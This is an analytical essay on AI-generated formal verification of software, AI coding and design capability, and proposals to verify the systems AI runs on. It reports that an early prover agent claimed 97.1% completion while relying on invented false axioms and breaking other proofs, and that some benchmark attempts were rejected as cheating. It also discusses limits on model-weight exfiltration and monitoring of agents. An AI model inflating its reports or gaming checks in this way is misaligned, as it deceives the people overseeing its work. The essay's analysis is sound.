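The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a month, the 239 programs would have taken a little over one person-year, not counting any earlier work on the models of RISC-V and Linux. seL4, a single program, took about 20 person-years. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that have to improve before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

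### What a fuzz test leaves out

A fuzz test usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the theorem covers only that order. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in chunks. Its fuzz test opens some data, reads from it once and closes it, which never causes a crash. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of to what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte input and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the fuzz test is valid even though the library has a serious bug that normal use could trigger.

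They propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses", which interpret the input as an arbitrary sequence of legal calls. Proving that such a harness never crashes would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have written harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges for AI provers. These proofs will be harder, because the prover must handle sequences of any length and data the library keeps between calls. Somebody also has to work out which calls are legal, which brings back part of the specification work that the fuzz tests avoided.

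Some existing proofs do more than rule out crashes. A fuzz test for a compression library may compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original, so proving that the test never fails also proves that decompressing the data restores the original. In a separate experiment, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

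The model of the computer is also limited to programs with a single thread, no separately loaded libraries and a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and a proof about the RISC-V program doesn't carry over to the x86 one, even though both come from the same source code.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a run of an x86 program from launch to exit, including glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use. glibc makes even simple programs complicated. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while the equivalent in the RISC-V work had 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

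Zellic's project began in mid-September 2026 and published its first proof on 30 October. Experts guided general-purpose AI models throughout. The theorem assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine and allows the program to crash while glibc starts up. The proof is a first step, but it suggests that the reliance on RISC-V is temporary.

### Signal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved more demanding properties of a single important program. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and other developers can use its protocol through a library called libsignal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified parts of the library as compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. They cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues. The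 proofs establish four properties:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | an outsider can't learn the first key |
| Authentication | you are talking to the person you think you are |
| Forward secrecy | someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | the conversation becomes secure again after a theft |

A program can lack all of these properties and still never crash. Cryptographers had already analysed Signal's protocol on paper, but programmers can make mistakes when implementing a sound protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

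People decided what to prove, and an AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under their guidance. A team of other agents then searched for the proofs without help. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. The technical report puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines, but the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions over three million, so the two figures may measure different things.

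The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. But the processor description can be reused, so a second project on the same type of chip should need less new review.

Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article, that the process took four weeks. Nine people signed the technical report. If all nine worked full-time for that period, the process would have taken about eight person-months, though building the system itself may have taken much longer.

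Schock also describes a check on the specification. DeepMind took two bugs that Signal had already fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. A specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through, so these results are good evidence that the specification isn't too weak in those two respects.

The proofs cover only a test program built around libsignal's functions for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the rest of the library (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026)). Like other cryptographic proofs, they also depend on the assumption that nobody can break the underlying ciphers.

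### When people write the contracts

Other projects fit the definition of proof-writing assistance more closely, because people supplied the specification before the AI began. Signal also uses curve25519-dalek, a library for the arithmetic behind its keys, which three people had spent five months verifying. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CryptoProver that started from the same top-level contracts, which state what each public function must return. It wrote all the internal specifications and proofs again in 11.4 hours, for $467.

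The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's achievement. CryptoProver also received a library of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts, which take people time to prepare. The original proof is public, so Claude Fable 5, the model behind CryptoProver, may have seen it in training, although Sun and colleagues blocked access to it during the run. Their second target, an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, is a cleaner test because nobody had verified it before. CryptoProver verified it against a specification that people had written from the published standard.

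An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had finished 97.1% of curve25519-dalek. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of them false, and that five others broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced those rules. In 451 rounds of work, the agent never broke the rule against changing the specification, which a program did enforce. Sun and colleagues now enforce all such rules with programs. The model usually had the ability it needed, since it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45 when given a fresh start.

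Another project took longer. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents proved that 22 functions in a decompression library use memory safely. This took 1,595 sessions over 70 days, or about 72 sessions per function. The agents could suggest changes to the specifications, but people decided whether to accept them. The agents used VST, a Rocq toolkit for C programs that leaves more of the proof to the agent than Verus does.

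### When AI writes the specification too

At the other extreme, Andrews and Zhang (2026) left almost everything to AI in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython is the program that runs most Python code, and Python has no precise definition apart from what CPython does. Claude Opus 5.5 translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, tested each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and proved theorems about the translations. A second agent reviewed the work, and by November 2026 it had accepted 4,071 functions, covering 16% of the code. By then the project had also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

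These proofs give a weaker guarantee than the ones about Signal, because they are about the Lean copies, and only testing connects the copies to the real program. Writing them has still been an effective way to find bugs, since it forces the agent to work out what happens in every unusual case.

The projects divide the work between people and AI in very different ways.

| Project | Who chose the property | Who wrote the specification | What was left to the AI |
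|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | a researcher at Anthropic | people, in Mathlib | definitions, intermediate theorems and proofs |
| Finite simple groups | Axiom | AI | definitions and proofs |
| 123 open-source libraries | Anthropic and Theorem | a tool, from developers' fuzz tests | proofs and bug fixes |
| Signal | human experts | an AI agent guided by people | proofs |
| curve25519-dalek | the people who first verified it | people, for the public functions | internal specifications and proofs |
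| liblzma | people | people, with suggestions from AI | proofs |
| x86 program with glibc | Zellic and V12 | experts working with AI | part of the proofs and the model |
| CPython | mostly AI | AI | nearly everything |

### Is this reliable proof-writing?

The earlier test was whether an AI system, given a program the size of seL4 and an approved specification, could produce an accepted proof nine times in ten without help. Program size is no longer the main obstacle, because the 18,000-instruction programs in Anthropic and Theorem's project are probably not much smaller than seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C. A line of C usually becomes a few machine instructions.

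The success rate is harder to judge, because teams choose their own targets and mostly publish what worked. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, so the count of 239 proofs doesn't give a success rate. AEGIS gives a better idea of the rate, because nobody had selected its statements for being provable. EasyProver proved about half of them, which is far below nine in ten, although more time would presumably help.

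Proving that seL4 meets its full specification is also much harder than proving that it never crashes. CryptoProver did prove full correctness for curve25519-dalek, but that library does arithmetic. seL4 needed its 150 invariants because a kernel has to handle interrupts and keep its data structures consistent from one operation to the next, and the library has no equivalent of either.

How much human help AI still needs depends partly on what counts as help. Prove2Me, the model of RISC-V and CryptoProver's enforcement programs all took expert work, but engineers can reuse them on the next target. The test rules out guidance on a particular proof, such as Zellic's experts gave. The provers for Signal and curve25519-dalek worked without such guidance.

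AI therefore already meets a lower standard. Engineers can reasonably expect it to do most or all of the proof by itself for a cryptographic library with good contracts, or for showing that a fuzz test never crashes. Nobody seems to have published the full test, with several unfamiliar kernels and a complete specification for each. Today's systems might well verify one such kernel with enough time and computing power, but verifying nine out of ten would be surprising, because EasyProver left nearly half of the AEGIS statements unproved even though each concerns only a single function.

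## How much software can AI design unaided, and did proof-writing come first?

By late 2026, AI agents could build a good deal of software from clear instructions, but nobody had shown that they could reliably decide what to build. Proof-writing is ahead of that kind of design. It isn't clearly ahead of coding, because AI learned to do day-long programming tasks and to write small verified projects within a few months of each other.

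The difference between coding and design affects how to interpret test results. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (July 2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", which means writing a small function to someone else's specification. Engineers also reorganise old code, move whole systems from one language to another, and document decisions for later engineers. Agents have improved greatly since the article appeared, but most tests still cover writing small, specified functions better than this other work.

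### Tasks with clear instructions

According to METR, GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert two and a quarter hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values). By February 2026, the task length had risen to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6.

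METR then began to run out of hard tasks. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the model had presumably reached about that level. Metavert found no later entry when it read METR's data in October. Longer tasks were added in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

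An agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and the people whose work set the human times were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

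METR also tests some models before their release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

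By September there was a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Real tasks at OpenAI

Success rates are lower on tasks people actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, which count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

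| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is much closer to ordinary software engineering.

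GPT-5 completed half of METR's two-and-a-quarter-hour tasks in August 2025, and OpenAI's agents did about as well on real tasks of similar length in October 2026. This rough comparison suggests that AI performance on real work is about 14 months behind its performance on benchmarks. Some of that gap may come from how the two groups count hours. OpenAI's hours are for researchers who know the code well, while METR's are for newcomers, who need more time, so a "three-hour" task may be harder at OpenAI than at METR.

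Better models are only part of the reason OpenAI's success rates rose. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. The way OpenAI judges success could also bias the figures. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended tasks probably have the most uncertain outcomes.

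The September report also shows that agents still needed help. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of it. A plan takes fewer words than a program, so that share understates how much planning agents do. The share also depends partly on what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

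Anthropic uses a looser measure, the share of work that Claude "led". Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

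All of this is evidence about AI research, which overlaps with software design but isn't the same skill, so an agent could be good at either one and poor at the other. A researcher has to guess which experiment will be informative, and can abandon the code afterwards. A software designer has to work out what users need and choose a structure that other people can still change years later.

### Open-ended work

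METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but models seem to be getting better at designing them. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its staff would use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement.

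Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of the models had the highest scores on its capabilities index. That standard is close to the everyday meaning of "reliable", but one research group's work is a narrow sample, and little of it may resemble software design.

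### Whole projects with proofs

The most direct comparison comes from tests in which the same agent writes both the program and the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) built 43 such tasks from real software, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from projects that people had already verified in other languages. Each task is a Lean project with several modules, in which the data types, the list of functions and the specifications are fixed. There are 2,705 specifications across the 43 tasks. The agent had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove every specification. In another version, which sounds easier, it received working code and had to write only the proofs.

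| Agent | Projects completed, code and proof | Projects completed, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

On these tasks, proving was much harder than programming, and having to write the code made surprisingly little difference. The best agent settled on its code, typically about 65 lines, within half an hour, and by then had written 883 lines of proof. It spent the rest of the time extending the proof to 1,077 lines, or about 17 for each line of code, not far from seL4's 23.

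Proofs were sometimes easier when agents could choose the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications for its own versions, compared with 201 for the code the researchers supplied. Choosing a simpler algorithm is a small design decision, and a sensible one when speed isn't required. But when agents got stuck on a proof, they usually kept working on it instead of restructuring the code to make it easier to verify.

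GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87% of the individual specifications but left 16 projects unfinished. Its failures were clustered. If each of the 63 specifications in an average project had failed independently 13% of the time, the agent would have completed such a project only about once in 5,000 attempts. The failures clustered because many specifications in an unfinished project depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. Finding such invariants is the same kind of work that took the seL4 team years.

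The weaker agents failed differently. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 hadn't started a proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. Both were still writing when time ran out, so more time would probably have helped. Of the remaining failures for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, a third were code or proofs that didn't compile, and Ye and colleagues rejected another 14% as cheating.

Vero measures how well agents can fill in a design, since people had already chosen the modules, the functions and the properties to prove. It also has no programs whose parts run at the same time, which are among the hardest to design and verify.

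### Real bugs with proofs

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent also has to work out the specification. They took SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports of bugs and missing features in Python projects, and added a formal specification and a verified solution for each. In one report, a plotting program cuts off the top of some histograms. The specification requires the edges of the plot to fit tightly around all of its points.

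Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues, meaning that its changes passed the project's hidden tests. Given a correct specification to verify against, it resolved 95.1%, cutting failures by two thirds. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

The agent's specifications usually failed because they covered only part of what the report asked for. Ma and colleagues report that only 56% passed an audit by other AI models, but also that 51% of the specifications from resolved issues and 92% of those from unresolved ones failed it. These figures can't all describe the same set, because if at least 51% failed in each group, no more than 49% could have passed overall. Even the 56% pass rate means that 44% of the specifications failed.

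This is good evidence that AI's ability to decide exactly what a program should do lags behind its ability to write the program and prove it correct. However, an AI system had written the supplied specifications with access to the correct solution and the hidden tests, so they gave the agent information about what those tests would check as well as something to prove. Some of the ten-point gain may come from that information rather than from verification.

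The 85% also overstates the agent's success. About a quarter of the changes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input, so perhaps 64% of the issues received a fully correct fix. The fixes are also small, averaging two functions and 14 lines. The proofs cover a model of the new code, written in a language that a verifier can check, and rely on assumptions about the older functions that the new code calls. The researchers compared the model with the Python on at least 100,000 generated inputs for each reference solution, but did not prove that the two match.

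Agents do much better when existing code defines the correct behaviour. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to make programs faster and prove that the results stayed the same. They succeeded with 156 of 189 small functions. In 17 larger applications, which an AI system had first translated into Lean, they produced 92 proved improvements. The functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications ran only 1.12 times as fast. The agents had to choose which parts of the applications to rewrite, a decision no checker could assess, and they often chose code that accounted for little of the running time.

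### A dated comparison

Each of these tests has a different pass mark, but putting them in order shows roughly when AI gained each skill and what people still had to supply. The table dates the *Vero* result to GPT-5.5's release, because the model already had the ability then.

| Date | Skill | What AI achieved | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Coding | half of tasks that take 2¼ hours (GPT-5) | clear instructions and automatic tests |
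| September 2025 | Code and proof | 27% of small programs in Lean | specifications |
| February 2026 | Coding | half of tasks that take about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | clear instructions and automatic tests |
| Spring 2026 | Code and proof | 27 of 43 small projects (GPT-5.5) | modules, function lists and specifications |
| October 2026 | Proofs | 53% of statements about Rust puzzles (EasyProver) | the proving system, but not the statements |
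| October 2026 | Real research tasks | 46% of those that take 2 to 4 hours | the choice and description of each task |
| Late 2026 | Proofs | security of Signal's protocol code; no crashes in 239 fuzz tests | the choice of properties, and tools |
| November 2026 | Open-ended work | no test design that METR's staff found useful | the general aim |

### How long is the lead?

Under a lenient definition, autonomous design means building what the instructions ask for, without help, about half the time. Opus 4.6 could do this for tasks that take a full working day by February 2026, and Opus 4.5 possibly could in November 2025, since its interval includes eight hours. GPT-5.5 reached the same mark for proof-writing, completing more than half of the *Vero* projects, about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. Earlier models might have done so too, but they weren't tested, so it is fairer to say that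 the two abilities arrived at about the same time.

Matching the tasks by human effort gives a different answer. The seL4 proof took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, people would need about 32 working days to verify 65 lines, compared with 12 hours for the coding tasks. If coding horizons double every four months, AI would reach 32-day coding tasks around August 2027, about 15 months after GPT-5.5. But seL4 was unusually difficult, and proof tools have improved since 2009. If people could write the *Vero* proofs in a tenth of that time, proof-writing's lead would shrink to about two months.

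Under the strict definition proposed for seL4, AI designs software unaided if, given only a general need, it produces a sound system nine times in ten and keeps it working for years. No AI system is known to have come close, so any date is an extrapolation. OpenAI's figures rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If they follow the S-shaped curve used earlier for lead times, they would reach 90% about 16 months later, in early 2028. The figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks give nearly the same date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision.

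That date is for tasks of a few hours that somebody has chosen and described. Autonomous software design in the strict sense should come later, unless progress speeds up. Proof-writing's lead also depends on how good the proof-writing has to be.

| Definition of design | Mark for proof-writing | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, compared by success rate | over half of the *Vero* projects | about zero |
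| Lenient, compared by human effort | over half of the *Vero* projects | 2 to 15 months |
| Strict | the level of late 2026, with a good specification | at least 15 months |
| Strict | nine in ten on unselected statements | at least 2 to 4 months |

The last row is based on EasyProver's success rate rising from 53% to 90% as fast as OpenAI's success rates have been rising, which would take 11 to 14 months. Proof-writing may well improve faster, as it did on small Lean programs between 2025 and 2026. If that pace continued on harder statements, its lead would grow by several months.

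Faster progress could shorten all of these leads. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If future progress on real tasks were also 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI's figures imply, the 16 months would become about eight. But METR's estimate may not extend to the open-ended tasks that determine the strict date.

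### Which hypothesis fits better?

Coding results so far fit poorly with the hypothesis that proof-writing gets well ahead of other AI capabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of real software issues but completed only 8 of 43 verified projects, so it seems better at programming than at proving, although the tests are too different to measure by how much.

The rival hypothesis, that the same ability drives both skills, explains why they advanced together. It also fits *Vero*, where the agents that completed more projects when given the code generally completed more when they had to write it themselves. It explains judgement less well, because the models that proved the Signal properties and found hundreds of bugs belong to the same generation as the ones whose test designs METR's staff wouldn't use.

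Hilton's forecast that only the vaguer software tasks would fall behind mathematics fits the evidence best so far. On this view, the important boundary falls within software engineering and separates proofs and well-specified coding from deciding what to build. SWE-PROOF shows this most clearly, because the same model moves from one kind of task to the other when it has to write its own specification.

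A single general ability could also produce this pattern if open-ended design is harder. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the gap is growing, as it should if design needs its own kind of training. The improvement from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year is weak evidence against a growing gap. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the question may not be settled before the answer matters.

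### What could distort the comparison

Computing effort affects these dates as much as the choice of model does. GPT-5.5 completed 27 *Vero* projects at extra-high effort but only 2 at its default setting, where it would not have passed the halfway mark. EasyProver also uses more computing effort than most coding tests allow. A fair comparison would allow the same effort for proofs and design, but nobody seems to have run one.

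Human working time is also an unreliable measure for long tasks. Cotra notes that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every four months, that moves the coding dates earlier by about one and a half to two months, which is as large as the lenient lead.

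Teams that publish proofs also choose which problems to attempt, whereas OpenAI's researchers need AI to do whatever their work requires, so the proof results look better by comparison. METR's staff and Epoch AI judge open-ended work by whether they would accept it, which is a tougher standard than passing a set of tests. Both differences make proof-writing's lead over design look longer than it is.

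The newest evidence is often withheld or published late. METR made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, to avoid helping other developers. If a company's unreleased models became good at software design, outsiders might not find out for months, and if proof-writing was only a few months ahead, its lead could be over by then.

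## What could be verified before AI systems work unsupervised?

Getting reliable proof-writing even a few months before autonomous software design would be useful if engineers had already decided what to verify. The most modest proposal is to secure software that millions of people already use. A more ambitious one is to verify the networks and operating systems that AI runs on. Some researchers go further and want proofs that an AI system's effects will stay within stated bounds. The more ambitious proposals need specifications that describe more of the world.

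### Widely used software

Anthropic believes most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit, so the programs that other software depends on are an obvious place to start verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets, each with a plan for getting people to adopt the verified version.

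Verified components seem to resist attack. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of HACMS, a project by the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into the real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter. The code around verified components is usually weaker. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of projects in which bugs repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components had none. Cryspen sells verification, so it has an interest in this finding, but the same thing happened with lean-zip.

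A proof of memory safety also doesn't rule out deliberate sabotage, because a backdoor can use memory safely. In 2024 someone planted a backdoor in xz-utils, the package that contains liblzma. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* cites the attack as a sign of how much people trust that code. Part of the backdoor was in the files that built the release, which a proof about the decoder's source code doesn't cover.

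Operating systems are a harder target, and AI has begun to verify small ones. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a teaching operating system, running on RISC-V. Many Claude Code agents worked in parallel, each editing specifications and proofs in its own copy of the project and merging the results. The proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents wrote specifications for individual kernel functions, but these don't appear in the final theorem, so nobody has to trust them. If two of these specifications conflict, the final proof fails. The work covers one small kernel that the team chose, which is far short of verifying nine out of ten unfamiliar kernels.

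Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives each of the following a probability above 80% by the end of 2027: proofs for the compilers clang and gcc, a proof of memory safety for Linux, and a proof of a whole chip. He cautions that AI may have written part of the specifications.

If the three results, each forecast at 80%, were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8³, or 51%. The chance is probably higher than that, because the same AI provers would work on all of them, so success with one would make the others more likely.

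The Linux forecast looks the boldest, since Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and xv6 is tiny. Irving's caveat matters more for the compilers, because memory safety needs only one definition, while a specification for a C compiler has to define what every C program means. An error in that specification could affect everything the compiler translates. Engineers can avoid some of this risk by proving properties of the compiled program, as DeepMind did for Signal. Keles points out that such proofs don't depend on the compiler, although somebody still has to describe the processor and the operating system correctly.

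### The infrastructure that AI runs on

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying that network equipment stops an AI agent from uploading more than a fixed amount of data. The specification is short because the equipment only has to count bytes and stop the upload at the limit, so nobody has to define theft or understand what the agent is doing.

Suppose a model's parameters take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the model out through the network would then take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But a model with a million users who each receive 10 kilobytes a day needs a limit of at least 10 gigabytes a day, and at that limit the copying would take only 200 days. The proof also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the model out on a disk or stealing a password, which fits into a few bytes.

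Other projects on the list would separate AI agents that share a machine. Organisations can now give each agent its own machine or container, but this is inefficient, so they may move to shared systems. Verified boundaries could then limit how fast information passes between agents. Enforcing these boundaries within a programming environment would require a verified compiler or runtime, which would make the project much larger. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes verified logs, which would guarantee a complete and unaltered record of what each agent did. The logs wouldn't stop an agent from doing anything, but people could use them to find out what it did unsupervised.

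RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for an entire data centre for running trained models. The design strictly separates the system's parts and connects them with verified protocols and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND believes engineers could build one today with proven technology. The data centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use.

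Software that can't be changed is inconvenient for users but very helpful for verification, because a proof stays valid as long as nobody changes the program. An ordinary cloud provider changes its software constantly, so it would have to keep updating its proofs.

### Bounds on what an AI system can do

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for proofs at every point where an AI system could do harm, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They took up a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed design software that would reject any design without a proof of safety, chips that would not run uncertified AI programs, and a DNA synthesiser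 and drones that would not operate without proofs of their own.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

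A very simple case is an AI system that controls the temperature of a vaccine store. Let x be the number of degrees above or below the target. Each minute the controller halves the deviation, and then draughts and sunlight change the temperature by w, which is at most 1 degree in either direction:

x (next minute) = x/2 + w, where |w| ≤ 1

The equation and the limit on w are the world model. The specification is that the store never gets more than 2 degrees from its target. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, then a minute later it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees, so by induction it never exceeds 2 degrees.

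If somebody leaves the door open and the temperature changes by 2 degrees in a minute, the deviation can reach 3 degrees. The proof is still valid, but the world model did not account for an open door.

A controller built from a neural network is much harder to analyse than one that halves a number. Ammann describes two ways around this, one of which is to train a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the system is safe and is much easier to check than to find. In the vaccine store, the certificate is the range from −2 to 2, because anyone can check that once the temperature is in that range, it never leaves.

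The other is to combine the AI controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller. The monitor checks whether the AI's next action could lead out of the safe range, and the backup takes over if it could. To guarantee safety alone, engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. They don't need to understand the neural network, but the people who run the store still need an accurate limit on w.

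Safeguarded AI, the research programme that Ammann directs, has moved towards the more modest proposals. It is part of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to demonstrate valuable AI applications with mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

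By version 2, in May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools, because the leading models had improved faster than it expected. That decision looks right in hindsight, since EasyProver wrote its proofs without special training.

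Some of those tools would help the people who approve specifications by looking for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, such as the closed door in the vaccine store. Others would let many agents work on very large proofs at once, with a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so any lead in proof-writing that begins later will have to rely on tools that others maintain.

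### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson's main objection to provable safety is that proofs are about symbols, and the physical world is hard to model exactly. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of its onboard software was free of certain errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to programming. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

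Biology is much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, you would have to predict its effects on a human body, possibly over years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of what it models. Google researchers mapped one millionth of a human brain in 2024, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Ruling out misinformation may be even harder, because a true statement can mislead people in the wrong context, and nobody knows in advance in what context a chatbot's answer will be used.

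Dickson also doubts that people could check such proofs for themselves. A customer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still can't tell whether the proof describes their machine, or whether someone has altered the machine's circuits. With a chatbot on the internet, the customer can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open problems, since anyone who relies on a proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

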